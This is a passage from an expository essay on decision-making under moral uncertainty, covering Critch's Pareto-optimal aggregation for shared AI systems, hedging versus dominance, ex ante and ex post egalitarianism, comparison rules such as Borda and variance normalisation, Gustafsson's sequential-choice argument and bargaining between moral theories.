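The proof replaces the two people with a single agent that is unsure which of two worlds it is in. One world works as Alice believes, and her utility is the right one to maximise there, while the other works as Bob believes, and his utility is the right one. The starting weights are the agent's initial credences in the two worlds. A policy is Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob exactly when it is the best policy for this agent. As the agent makes observations, it updates its credences by Bayes' rule, which shifts the weights. These weights play the same role as P(i | s) in Ruth's decision.

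But Ruth believes in the connection between facts and values, whereas for Alice and Bob, as Critch acknowledges, it is a fiction used to make the mathematics work. A red cake is no evidence that Alice's interests matter more. If we subtract 20 from each cake score and divide by 10, we get 1 for a whole cake, −2 for none and 0 for half, the same numbers as in the duel. Each person must therefore put their chance of getting the whole cake above 2/3 to prefer the cake policy to splitting, and the policy fails the no-betting test.

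Whether a machine should follow Critch's rule therefore depends on whether ex ante agreement should count. Nehring's liberal defence applies to friends who stake their own cake, but Critch is mainly concerned with nations that might share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build rival ones. Their governments would be betting on behalf of their citizens. Critch gives the practical reply that the parties may be less willing to share a system if its policy leaves attractive bets unused. Critch and Russell note that this benefit depends on the parties keeping to the agreement after one of them has lost a bet.

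The result also leaves much of the bargaining problem unsolved. A machine that serves only Alice is Pareto-optimal, so the theorem does not show which starting weights are fair. It assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and no longer update on them, which rules out complementary ignorance. People might also misreport their beliefs to gain influence. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) brought the result to a wider machine-learning audience, again with weights that move towards whichever party predicts better.

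A related difficulty arises even when an AI system serves only one person. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers a system that learns a person's tastes from their choices but forms its own beliefs about the world. Even if it learns the tastes perfectly, it may choose differently from the person because it expects different results from the same actions. The paper concludes that we should analyse the person and the system as two agents with different expected utilities.

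## Can an agent hedge between objectives without violating dominance?

An agent who is unsure between two objectives may prefer an option that is tolerable on both. Sometimes that option also has the highest expected score, as splitting the medicine between Anne and Charlotte did for Susan, although neither of her views ranked it first. A hedger would still take the tolerable option when a riskier one had a higher expected score.

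Suppose an agent has credence 1/2 in each of two objectives, R1 and R2, and scores both on a common scale. She can choose a safe option, S, or a lottery, L, whose outcome depends on a fair coin.

| Option | Heads: scores on R1 and R2 | Tails: scores on R1 and R2 | Expected score on each objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
| S | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.45 |

The coin toss gives no evidence about which objective is correct, so L dominates S ex ante by both overall and conditional credences. But L does not dominate S ex post, because whichever way the coin lands, the agent will have credence 1/2 that she has scored nothing on the correct objective, whereas S guarantees her 0.45.

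To hedge, Rosa and Edith both take square roots of scores, so that a gain from a low score counts for more than an equal gain from a high one. Rosa takes the square root of each realised score and then averages. She values L at (√1 + √0)/2 = 0.5 and S at √0.45, or about 0.67, so she chooses S and violates ex ante dominance. Edith works out each objective's expected score first and then averages the square roots. She values L at √0.5, or about 0.71, and S at 0.67, so she chooses L, as ex ante dominance requires. But she knows in advance that, whichever way the coin lands, L will then be worth only 0.5 to her and she will wish she had S.

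Edith violates a principle we can call consistency across states: if an agent would prefer one option whatever the state turned out to be, she should prefer it beforehand. This can leave her worse off. Suppose that after the toss someone offers to replace her result with 0.4 on both objectives. She accepts, because √0.4 is about 0.63. But she would have had 0.45 on both if she had chosen S at the start. If she foresees the offer, she can choose S straight away or find a way to bind herself to L.

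Rosa's difficulty is that she turns down an option with a higher expected score on whichever objective is correct. Her choice also depends on how she groups her decisions. Suppose she faces the same choice several times, with a new coin each time, and takes square roots of her total scores. Between choosing S every time and choosing L every time, she still prefers S for four tosses (1.342 to 1.338) but prefers L for five (1.522 to 1.5), because heads and tails tend to even out. If she hedges separately on each toss, she gives up expected score for protection that a run of tosses would mostly provide anyway.

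The same conflict arises for any agent who finds (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally good but prefers their midpoint to both, whether or not she uses square roots. The agent who multiplied her scores is one example. If such an agent's preferences have no sudden jumps, she also prefers some option just below the midpoint to both (1, 0) and (0, 1), but a coin toss between those two dominates it. She can therefore have at most two of ex ante dominance, consistency across states, and hedging. Giving up hedging leads back to the weighted sum.

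### The same conflict between people

Welfare economists encountered this problem when Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem in 1967. If R1 and R2 stand for two people, L is one of Diamond's two options. The other, D, gives the first person 1 and the second person 0 however the coin lands. Both options have the same total, so Harsanyi's observer is indifferent. As Mongin and Pivato explain, Diamond prefers L because it gives the second person a "fair shake". Edith agrees, valuing L at 0.71 and D at 0.5. But anyone who finds (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally good must also find each possible result of L exactly as good as D. Diamond concluded that the observer need not obey expected utility theory.

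Harsanyi replied that the observer should meet ordinary standards of rationality. Sen pointed out that this begs the question, since Diamond's example tests what those standards are. Mark Machina later described a mother with one present and two children. She would rather draw lots than simply hand the present to one of them, and this preference does not look irrational.

Harsanyi's other reply was that a "great lottery of life" has already determined who each person is. Someone who did not yet know which of the two people she was would have an even chance of getting 1 under both D and L, so she would have no reason to prefer L. Grant and colleagues answer that an observer may treat lotteries over identities differently from lotteries over outcomes.

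Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, argues instead that if a fair lottery matters in Diamond's case, losing after a fair lottery should score higher than losing without one. The observer can then prefer L to D without inconsistency.

Fleurbaey argues that Edith's approach, which economists call ex ante egalitarianism, has worse problems. Suppose climate change will either help people at extreme latitudes and harm those at low latitudes, or do the reverse. Either outcome would be far worse than no climate change, because it would be so unequal. But if nobody's expected welfare falls, an ex ante egalitarian has to call the change harmless.

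Rosa's approach is a form of ex post egalitarianism, which judges the distribution in each state before averaging over states. Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, whom Mongin and Pivato quote, defend it with the slogan that policymakers should seek "the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects". Fleurbaey faults this approach too, because Rosa's concern for equality makes her more cautious than either person about a risk they share equally. Suppose option T gives both people 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. T never produces inequality, and both people expect 0.5 from it, but Rosa still prefers S.

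Fleurbaey's solution is to replace each state's scores with their equally distributed equivalent, the score that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then to average over states. If we evaluate scores by averaging their square roots, the equivalent of (1, 0) is ((√1 + √0)/2)², or 0.25.

| Rule | L | D | T | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the scores | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Rosa: average square root of realised scores | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
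| Edith: average square root of expected scores | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Fleurbaey: expected equally distributed equivalent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Fleurbaey's rule ranks S above L but below T. It violates ex ante dominance only where there is inequality. Fleurbaey proves that an observer must rank options this way if she respects consistency across states, unanimity when nothing is uncertain, and unanimity when everyone fares equally in every state. Consistency allows her to replace the scores in each state with their equivalent. The resulting prospects contain no inequality, so by unanimity she must rank them by expected score.

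One drawback, which Fleurbaey acknowledges, is that people unaffected by a decision can change its result. Suppose a third person scores 1 whatever happens. T is then worth (1 + 1/9)/2, or about 0.56, while S is worth ((2√0.45 + 1)/3)², or about 0.61. The rule now ranks S above T, although the first two people still expect more from T and the third is indifferent. An agent who applied this rule to objectives could reverse her choice just by adding an objective on which the options tie.

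Other economists mix the two approaches. An agent who gives weight λ to Edith's valuation and 1 − λ to Rosa's prefers L when λ is above about 0.82 and S when it is lower. She violates consistency in one case and dominance in the other. Fleurbaey objects that such mixtures combine the drawbacks of both approaches.

### Deciding as you would with full information

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, give the most direct argument for putting consistency before ex ante dominance. They start from a 2009 decision by the US Preventive Services Task Force, which recommended against routine breast cancer screening for women in their forties because the expected harms to each woman modestly outweighed the expected benefits. But screening would have greatly helped the women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off.

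In Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's simplified case, two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger named Teresa treats them. One medicine leaves both with a considerable visual impairment, worth 0.8 to each. The other gives one child perfect sight, worth 1, and leaves the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65, with equal chances for each child. The second medicine has the higher expected value for each boy, 0.825. However, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that if Teresa knew which boy would do worse under it, she would rightly choose the first medicine for his sake, whichever boy it was. They conclude that she should choose the first medicine now, because a rational agent should follow a ranking that she knows she would hold with full information.

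Teresa might try to justify the risky medicine by telling each boy that it was his best chance, given what she knew. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that a guardian who approves of the risky medicine for this reason does so only out of ignorance. If Teresa could easily find out who would lose, she ought to, and she could not then defend the risky medicine to the loser by saying that his guardian had not known.

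Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument leaves room for disagreement. They make the patients children so that respect for the patients' own choices is not at issue, but adults who chose the gamble for themselves might have a stronger claim to it. In *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, a later paper on choices that affect who will exist, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey give weight to people's expected well-being as well as their final well-being. One can also deny that ex ante Pareto favours the risky medicine at all. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* defends a stricter reading, on which the principle favours an option only if it is better for everyone however we pick them out. The risky medicine is worse for "the boy who will do worse", so the principle does not recommend it.

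Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also note that their argument does not apply when only one person's interests are at stake, because full information would then favour different options in different states. The choice between L and S is like this when R1 and R2 are rival hypotheses, since only the score on the correct one counts.

| What the agent learns | What she would then choose |
|---|---|
| Only how the coin landed | S either way, if she hedges |
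| Only which objective is correct | L either way |
| The coin landed heads and R1 is correct, or tails and R2 | L |
| The coin landed heads and R2 is correct, or tails and R1 | S |

Full information therefore gives the hedger no general reason to choose S. She can appeal only to partial information about the coin, and partial information about the objective supports L just as uniformly. Conditional ex ante dominance is itself a rule for deciding as one would if one knew which objective was correct. An agent who adds up scores can respect both kinds of information, since she prefers L after learning either fact alone.

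### Is there anyone to be fair to?

Teresa has a reason to sacrifice some expected welfare for equality, because Bill is a real person who can ask her to justify his doing badly so that Adam can do better. An agent owes no such justification to an incorrect objective.

Harsanyi's lottery of life also has more force here. It is a thought experiment when applied to people, but an agent who is unsure between R1 and R2 really doesn't know which is correct. Under each of D, L and T, she has credence 1/2 that the outcome scores 1 on the correct objective and credence 1/2 that it scores 0. Tossing a coin to give R2 a chance adds nothing, because her uncertainty already includes R2's chance of being correct.

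This makes L, D and T a useful test of a hedger's motives. Edith ranks L above D, and Fleurbaey's rule ranks T above L. Both distinctions make sense if R1 and R2 are people, who can have unequal chances or unequal results. But for a single agent with two hypotheses, all three options offer the same chances of the same scores on the correct objective. We would need a special argument to show that she should care about anything else. Some writers treat theories as parties who bargain with one another, but that needs its own defence.

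Only Rosa's form of hedging passes the test. She values all three options equally and prefers S because she dislikes risk, not because she wants to be fair. But we have assumed that each objective ranks gambles by their average score, so Rosa is certain that the correct objective favours L, and she chooses S anyway. Dietrich asks what could justify imposing an attitude to risk that does not come from the objectives. If Rosa thinks that an even chance of 1 or 0 is worse than a certain 0.45, she apparently doubts that the correct objective ranks gambles by their averages. She should then build her caution into the objectives. If both objectives rank gambles by the average square root of the score, S dominates L ex ante, and she can choose S without violating dominance.

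### When the objectives themselves dislike risk

When objectives have their own attitudes to risk, the instruction to maximise expected value is ambiguous. Dietrich and Jabarian distinguish four ways to follow it. We can define these using states if we assume, as they do, that facts and objectives are independent. Let Q_i be the value that objective i gives to a risky option or a gamble over scores. Let p_a be the gamble over scores that an agent faces if she chooses a without knowing the state or the correct objective, and let p_{a,s} be the gamble that remains when she knows the state is s but not which objective is correct.

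- Standard Expectationalism: Σ_i P(i) Q_i(a). Each objective evaluates the whole option, and the agent averages the results.
- Ex-Post Expectationalism: Σ_s P(s) Σ_i P(i) R_i(a,s). The agent averages final scores and ignores the objectives' attitudes to risk.
- Reverse Expectationalism: Σ_s P(s) Σ_i P(i) Q_i(p_{a,s}). In each state, every objective evaluates the risk that comes from not knowing which objective is correct.
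- Ex-Ante Expectationalism: Σ_i P(i) Q_i(p_a). Every objective evaluates the combined risk from both sources.

Suppose both objectives value a gamble by averaging the square roots of the scores and squaring the result, so that an even chance of 1 or 0 is worth 0.25. All four rules value S at 0.45 because it involves no risk, but they disagree about the other options. One option now ex ante dominates another if every objective values it more highly by its own Q_i.

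| Rule | L | D | T | Ex ante dominance | Consistency across states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Always respects it | Can violate it |
| Ex-Post | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Can violate it | Always respects it |
| Reverse | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Can violate it | Always respects it |
| Ex-Ante | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Respects it here | Respects it here |

D and T are scaled-down versions of Dietrich and Jabarian's two examples. In D, the facts are certain and only the objective is uncertain, while in T, the objectives agree about each outcome and only the coin flip is uncertain. Standard Expectationalism penalises only the risk in T, and Reverse Expectationalism only the risk in D.

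The Ex-Post and Reverse rules violate ex ante dominance. They prefer T to S, even though both objectives value S at 0.45 and T at 0.25. Standard Expectationalism respects ex ante dominance because it adds up the objectives' own valuations, but it can be inconsistent across states. Before the toss, it values S at 0.45 and L at 0.25, so it prefers S. After the toss, no factual risk remains, so it values L at 0.5 and prefers L however the coin lands, which is Edith's problem in reverse. All four rules respect ex post dominance, provided that every objective values a gamble more when the gamble's scores improve.

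Ex-Ante Expectationalism violates neither principle here, and it ranks the options exactly as Rosa does. If an agent is certain that the correct objective is risk-averse in this way, her hedging needs no further defence. Dietrich and Jabarian call a rule risk-impartial if it adopts the attitude to risk that the agent believes is correct, but they do not argue that every agent should use one. They also show that the four rules belong to a much larger family, with one rule for each way of dividing up the information an agent might imagine having when she evaluates an option.

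### When the objectives disagree about risk

Ex-Ante Expectationalism works well in the last example because both objectives treat risk the same way. Now suppose that R1 ranks gambles by their average score, while R2 still uses square roots. The agent again has credence 1/2 in each objective, and thinks that a given score is worth the same on both. So if she is uncertain only about which objective is correct, swapping the scores on R1 and R2 should make no difference to her.

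| Option | Heads: scores on R1 and R2 | Tails: scores on R1 and R2 | Value on R1 | Value on R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 and 0.45 | 0 and 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| b | 0.45 and 1 | 0.45 and 0 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Option a is better on both objectives because it places the gamble on the risk-tolerant one. But in each state, b is a with the two scores swapped. The agent should therefore be indifferent between a and b after either result of the toss, and consistency requires her to be indifferent beforehand too. Bradley's proof about Jocelyn and Kit has the same structure.

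So if she keeps treating equal scores as equally valuable, she can stay consistent only by violating dominance. The Ex-Post, Reverse and Ex-Ante rules all do this. They value a and b equally, and if b's certain score on R1 rises from 0.45 to 0.46, they prefer b, although a is still better on both objectives. Standard Expectationalism avoids the violation by preferring a, but it gives up consistency.

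If she keeps both dominance and consistency, she has to stop treating equal scores as equally valuable. She can add a multiple of the score on R1 to a multiple of the square root of the score on R2. Option a then wins whatever positive multiples she uses. But if both multiples are 1, raising R2's score from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.1 to the total, ten times as much as the same improvement on R1, while raising it from 0.99 to 1 adds only about 0.005, half as much as on R1. Changing the multiples cannot make equal improvements on R1 and R2 count equally throughout the scale.

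That is a real drawback for an agent who thought she had a common measure of value. It is easier to accept if, as Riedener holds, the numbers represent only how much improvements count in gambles. In that case, the original scores on R2 were never the right numbers to compare with R1. Nissan-Rozen, in *Against Moral Hedging* (2015), rejects maximising expected value across moral theories altogether. An agent who agrees can still choose a over b, since a is better on both objectives. But she cannot use dominance to choose between D and S, because D is better on R1 and S is better on R2.

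## Does dominance spare the agent from comparing objectives?

Changing an objective's unit cannot create or remove dominance, so an agent can recognise a dominating option without knowing how a point on R1 compares with a point on R2. Moving an objective's zero makes no difference either. Suppose we replace each objective's scores with

R_i′(a,s) = k_i R_i(a,s) + c_i,

where k_i is positive and both numbers can differ between objectives. Then for any two options,

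C_i′(a) − C_i′(b) = k_i [C_i(a) − C_i(b)].

The difference between the scores of a and b keeps its sign, so a dominates b on the new scores exactly when it did on the old ones. In *Moral Uncertainty*, scores that permit such changes form an interval scale. On such a scale, one difference can be twice as large as another on the same objective, but it can't be compared with differences on other objectives.

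An agent who adds up weighted scores must compare units across objectives, because the sum depends on the units, as the choice between the safe drug and the risky ones showed. She must also compare levels, but only if her acts can change which objective is correct.

Ex post dominance requires even less information, because it still holds after any change to the scores that keeps outcomes in the same order. Such a change can overturn ex ante dominance. Suppose an objective gives one option an even chance of scoring 10 or 0 and another a certain score of 4. The gamble has the higher expected score, 5. If we replace every score with its square root, the gamble's expected score is 1.58 and the certain option's is 2, so the certain option is now better. An objective that only ranks outcomes from best to worst can therefore support ex post dominance but not ex ante dominance.

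### How few choices dominance settles

Jane's risotto dominated the foie gras because she would have enjoyed the two dishes equally. If she would have enjoyed the foie gras even slightly more, the foie gras would score higher on the view that animal welfare has no moral value, and neither dish would dominate.

Tarsney's *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017) makes the same point about eating meat and abortion, which many writers on moral uncertainty treat as promising cases for dominance. Going without meat seems clearly permissible, while eating it may be seriously wrong, and the same can seem true of continuing a pregnancy and ending one. But a particular person may have strong non-moral reasons to eat meat or to end a pregnancy.

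| Option | If the riskier act is seriously wrong | If the riskier act is permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Eat meat | A serious wrong | The preferred meal |
| Eat vegetarian food | Nothing wrong | A less enjoyable meal |
| End the pregnancy | A serious wrong | No unwanted pregnancy |
| Continue the pregnancy | Nothing wrong | An unwanted pregnancy |

The personal costs in the last column remove dominance from both choices. Counting only moral reasons would restore it, but Tarsney notes that this assumes moral reasons always override others, and a reasonable agent should be uncertain about that too.

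An agent can still have good reason to avoid meat. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, imagine someone who only slightly prefers the taste of meat and has credence 0.6 that eating it is fine and 0.4 that it is morally on a par with cannibalism. If we score the extra enjoyment at 1, avoiding meat has the higher expected score whenever the possible wrong counts for more than 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Most people would agree that something like cannibalism matters more than 1.5 times as much as a slightly nicer dinner, but that is still an intertheoretic comparison, though a very rough one. An unwanted pregnancy is a far greater burden than a slightly worse dinner, so a rough comparison may not settle whether to end one.

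Dominance also becomes rarer as the agent considers more objectives, since a new objective can break a dominance relation but never create one. Suppose each objective were equally likely to favour either of two options, independently of the others. Two objectives would agree half the time, five would all agree one time in 16, and ten would all agree one time in 512. Real objectives agree more often than this, but adding more of them still makes dominance rarer.

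Tarsney goes further, arguing that an agent should give at least some credence to every moral view that isn't ruled out by logic or the meanings of words. For any two options, some possible objective will then favour each over the other, so strictly speaking no option dominates. Tarsney concludes that dominance is useful only as an approximation to a fuller theory, such as maximising expected value, when the opposing views are very improbable. Using this approximation still implicitly compares objectives, because someone who ignores an objective with a credence of one in a million is assuming that its stakes are not a million times larger.

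Dominance comes closest to working when the options require the same personal sacrifice. In Tarsney's example, a billionaire gives $1 million to an art museum every year, until a friend suggests giving it to a health programme in poor countries instead. Tarsney thinks it highly implausible that the museum is the better choice, and the main doubt is whether helping the poor is a duty or merely admirable. Even a view on which only the billionaire's own interests matter need not favour the museum, since both gifts cost the same. The health programme is then better on some views and not worse on any view that deserves much credence.

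### Objectives that are indifferent or give no ranking

The weaker form of dominance allows ties, so an agent can disregard an objective that ranks all her options equally. The philosopher Jacob Ross extended this idea to nihilism, the view that nothing is good or bad, right or wrong. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, Ross imagines having credence 0.99 in nihilism and 0.01 in a theory on which it is better to send a runaway trolley to the left than to the right. The theory provides some reason to send the trolley left, and nihilism provides no reason to send it right, so the rational choice is to send it left.

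MacAskill objected that the principle behind this argument can lead to a cycle. The principle requires an agent to choose x over y if some theory favours x and none favours y. Suppose she has some credence in three theories. The first ranks x above y and cannot compare z with either. The second ranks y above z and cannot compare x with either. The third ranks z above x and cannot compare y with either. The principle then requires her to choose x over y, y over z and z over x. MacAskill avoids the cycle by applying the principle only when every theory that doesn't favour x ranks x and y as equal. But under nihilism, options are neither better than one another nor equally good, so this change also blocks Ross's argument.

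Tarsney restores the argument with a definition of equality from John Broome. Two options are equal if neither is better than the other, anything better than one is better than the other, and each is better than the same things. Nihilism meets these conditions trivially, because nothing is better than anything. The three theories in the cycle don't meet them. On the first theory, for example, x is better than y but z is not better than y, so x and z are not equal and the principle doesn't apply to them.

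A second difficulty, which is harder to remove, is that some nihilists reject every claim about what anyone should do, including the claim that people should choose dominating options. An agent with credence 0.99 in this kind of nihilism can have a credence of at most 0.01 in the dominance principle. Tarsney thinks Ross's argument succeeds only if the principle binds people who don't believe it, which is a form of externalism about rationality.

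### Rules that avoid comparisons

When dominance does not settle which option is better, an agent might use one of several rules that rely only on her credences and what each objective contains.

| Rule | What the agent maximises |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | R_f(a), where f is the objective with the highest credence |
| Borda rule | Σ_i P(i) × (number of options that rank below a on objective i, minus the number that rank above it) |
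| Equal ranges | Σ_i P(i) R_i(a) / (highest score on i − lowest score on i) |
| Equal variances | Σ_i P(i) R_i(a) / σ_i, where σ_i is the standard deviation of the options' scores on i |

The Borda rule comes from voting theory and needs only rankings. In an example from *Moral Uncertainty*, a judge is confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She can convict, order a retrial or acquit. She has credence 0.35 in a theory that ranks the options, from best to worst, as convict, retrial, acquit. She has credence 0.34 in one that ranks them retrial, acquit, convict, and 0.31 in one that ranks them acquit, retrial, convict. Under My Favourite Theory, she should convict, although she has credence 0.65 that this is the worst option. Under the Borda rule, convicting scores −0.6, a retrial 0.68 and acquitting −0.08, so she should order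 a retrial.

But the Borda rule ignores the size of differences. Suppose three options score 10, 9 and 0 on R1 and 0, 90 and 100 on R2, with credence 1/2 in each objective. The second option is nearly the best on both, yet all three have a Borda score of zero. If we equalise ranges, the second option scores 0.9 on both objectives, and each of the others scores 1 on one and 0 on the other. These are the scores of the safe drug and the two risky ones, so the second option wins. It also wins if we equalise variances.

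Ted Lockhart proposed equal ranges to treat theories fairly. *Moral Uncertainty* objects that this gives too much influence to theories that sort acts into just two groups. Suppose Sophie could save her family by lying to a murderer. She has credence 0.01 in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong, and 0.99 in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion people living in agony. If we equalise the ranges over all conceivable acts, a lie on the first theory is as bad as that outcome on the second. Sophie should then refuse to lie, even if her credence in the first theory were one in a hundred million.

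Equalising variances reduces this influence. An objective that gives every option the same score cannot affect the choice, and the standard deviation measures how far an objective's scores are from that case. *Moral Uncertainty* therefore argues that objectives with equal variance and equal credence affect the choice equally. It recommends equalising variances for objectives on interval scales that cannot be compared, and the Borda rule for objectives that only rank the options.

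An agent must also decide which options to include when she calculates the ranges, variances or Borda scores. *Moral Uncertainty* tentatively favours including only the options available in the present choice, because nobody can survey every conceivable option. Removing a losing option can then change the winner. Suppose a manager, Jason, is choosing between applicants A, B and C. He has credence 0.3 in the ranking A, B, C, 0.3 in B, C, A and 0.4 in C, A, B. Under the Borda rule, C scores 0.2, A scores 0 and B scores −0.2, so C wins. If A withdraws, Jason has credence 0.6 that B ranks above C, so he should hire B.

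### Gustafsson's argument

*Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) shows that all these rules can lead an agent to follow a plan that is worse in expectation on every objective than another available plan.

Suppose an agent has credence 1/2 in each of R1 and R2. She is about to read a new argument that will support one of them, and she thinks it is equally likely to support either. After reading it, she will have credence 0.6 in the objective it supports. She will then choose between going up and going down.

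| What she has learned | Option | Score on R1 | Score on R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument supports R1 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| The argument supports R1 | Down | 4 | 4 |
| The argument supports R2 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| The argument supports R2 | Down | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory and the other rules, she should go up in both cases. With only two options, the Borda rule and the two equalising methods give each objective the same gap between its best and worst options, so the objective with the higher credence determines the choice.

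Before she reads the argument, her credence that it will support R1, conditional on R1 being correct, is 0.6. The plan of always going up therefore has a conditional expected score on R1 of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and by symmetry the same score on R2. Always going down scores 4 on both, so it has conditional ex ante dominance. More generally, if her credence will rise to 1/2 + ε, always going up scores 3 + 4ε, which is less than 4 whenever ε is below 1/4.

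One could instead use the agent's overall credences, as she thinks each piece of news equally likely. In this case, going up would then score 3 and still lose. But overall credences give the wrong result in a variant from Gustafsson, where the agent's credence in the supported objective rises to 3/4, and going down scores 2 on that objective and 6 on the other. If the scores share a scale, going up has an expected score of 4 at either choice and going down has 3, so an agent who adds up scores goes up. With conditional credences, the plans of always going up and always going down have the same expected scores as before, 4 and 3. With overall credences they have 3 and 4, so the sensible plan would count as dominated. Conditional credences are therefore more trustworthy here, as they were for Ruth's booking.

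The stakes here depend on what the agent learns, which may seem odd. Gustafsson removes this feature by letting a chance event unrelated to the news decide which choice she faces. In the revised case, going down scores 6 on both objectives, while going up scores 7 on one and 1 on the other. If the news leaves her with a credence of 0.6 in one objective, the rules lead her to a plan worth 5.3 on each objective, although always going down is worth 6 on each.

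A defender of these rules could let the agent choose a plan at the start and stick to it. Neither objective favours always going up, so My Favourite Theory would no longer recommend that plan. Gustafsson replies that the agent would then be ignoring the new argument, and that it's unclear why her choice at one moment should govern all her later ones.

Another response is to equalise scores over every possible option, which keeps the scale the same between choices. But there seem to be infinitely many possible options, which leaves Borda scores undefined. A theory such as total utilitarianism also has no best possible outcome, so it has no range. *Moral Uncertainty* handles infinite sets by giving each option a size, with the sizes adding up to 1. Gustafsson objects to basing these sizes on the agent's earliest credences, because those credences should not determine what she ought to do now.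 Equalising over all the plans available at the start would avoid the bad result, but would make the agent's choice depend on options she can no longer reach.

Always going up is worse only in expectation, since it earns 5 rather than 4 when the news supports the correct objective. A rule that permits any undominated option allows the worse plan but does not require it. Gustafsson does not claim that objectives have a true common scale, and thinks that comparisons between theories are probably arbitrary. The agent needs to keep the same exchange rate between objectives throughout.

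Even a strange rate lets her avoid dominated plans. Suppose she treats a point on R1 as worth ten points on R2, so she goes up when the argument supports R1 and down when it supports R2. This plan has conditional expected scores of 4.6 on R1 and 2.8 on R2. It may be unwise, but it is not dominated, since its expected score is higher on R1 and lower on R2 than that of always going down. Norms of belief might rule out some rates, as Riedener's constructivism holds, but she can avoid dominated plans even if those norms don't single out one rate.

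### Two choices in a row

A simpler example has no uncertainty about results. An agent first chooses between a, which adds 10 points on R1, and b, which adds 1 point on R2. She later chooses between c, which adds 1 point on R1, and d, which adds 10 points on R2. Her credences are 0.49 in R1 and 0.51 in R2 at the first choice, and the reverse at the second.

If she follows her favourite objective each time, she takes b and then c.

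| Options taken | Total on R1 | Total on R2 |
|---|---|---|
| b then c | 1 | 1 |
| a then d | 10 | 10 |
| a then c | 11 | 0 |
| b then d | 0 | 11 |

She ends up with 1 point on each objective when she could have had 10 on each. Equalising the stakes within each choice gives the same result. This method treats 10 points on R1 as equal to 1 point on R2 at the first choice, and 1 point on R1 as equal to 10 points on R2 at the second. The exchange rate changes by a factor of 100 between the two choices, although the objectives stay the same.

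*Moral Uncertainty* questions whether agents with cyclical preferences are open to exploitation, and so gives little weight to some arguments based on sequences of choices. This example requires neither cyclical preferences nor an exploiter. We can also see that the agent has done badly without putting the objectives on a common scale, because 10 is more than 1 on both.

Now suppose she adds up the scores, and a point on R2 is always worth w points on R1. At the first choice, she takes b only if 0.51w is more than 4.9, so w must be above about 9.6. At the second, she takes c only if 0.51 is more than 4.9w, so w must be below about 0.10. No value of w meets both conditions. She takes a and c if w is very low, b and d if it is very high, and a and d for every value in between.

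A large enough change in her credences could still lead her to choose b and then c. Let p be her credence in R1 at the first choice and q her credence in R1 at the second. She takes b only if p/(1 − p) is less than w/10, and c only if q/(1 − q) is more than 10w. Her odds on R1 must therefore rise more than a hundredfold, whatever w is. If w is 1, her credence must rise from below 1/11 to above 10/11. She could not have expected this, because a coherent agent's current credence equals the expected value of her credence after learning more. If her credence is below 1/11, she must think it less than 10% likely that it will rise above 10/11. Ending up with 1 point on each objective would then be bad luck after surprising evidence.

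### Bargaining between objectives

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examine a rule that uses the size of differences within each objective but needs no common scale. They treat the objectives as parties negotiating over what the agent will do, and adapt a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining between people. The agent maximises

Π_i [C_i(a) − d_i]^P(i).

Here Π is the product over all the objectives, and d_i is objective i's score at the disagreement point, which in ordinary bargaining is what happens if talks fail. An option is eligible only if it scores at least d_i on every objective i. (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use ordinary expected scores, which equal C_i when state and objective are independent.) Multiplying R2's scores by ten multiplies every option's product by the same factor, and adding a constant to those scores changes C_2 and d_2 equally, so neither change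 affects the choice.

If all the scores are above the disagreement point, raising any one of them raises the product. The agent therefore never chooses an option when another option in the same bargain dominates it. But this guarantee holds only within a single bargain, so it depends on which choices she considers together.

Suppose the agent faces the same two choices, and the disagreement point is the worst available score on each objective. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt let the agent randomise, and prove that when the objectives favour different options out of two, she should choose each objective's favourite with a probability equal to her credence in that objective. If she bargains over each choice separately, she takes a with probability 0.49 and later d with probability 0.49. Her expected total is then 5.41 on each objective, and she has about a one in four chance of ending up with b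 and c. If she bargains over both choices at once, she takes a and d for certain, as long as her credence in R1 is between 1/11 and 10/11. To do this, she must foresee the second choice and then keep to her plan.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a similar example. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality.

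| Combination | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support homeless people | −10 | 10 |

Jenny tosses a coin twice if she bargains over each choice separately, and her expected score is 0 on both theories. If she bargains over both choices together, she lets two die and reduces extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories. Nobody can bargain over every choice of a lifetime at once, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no natural way to divide life into smaller bargains. An agent who adds up the theories' scores using fixed weights doesn't have this problem when the theories treat the two issues as separate.

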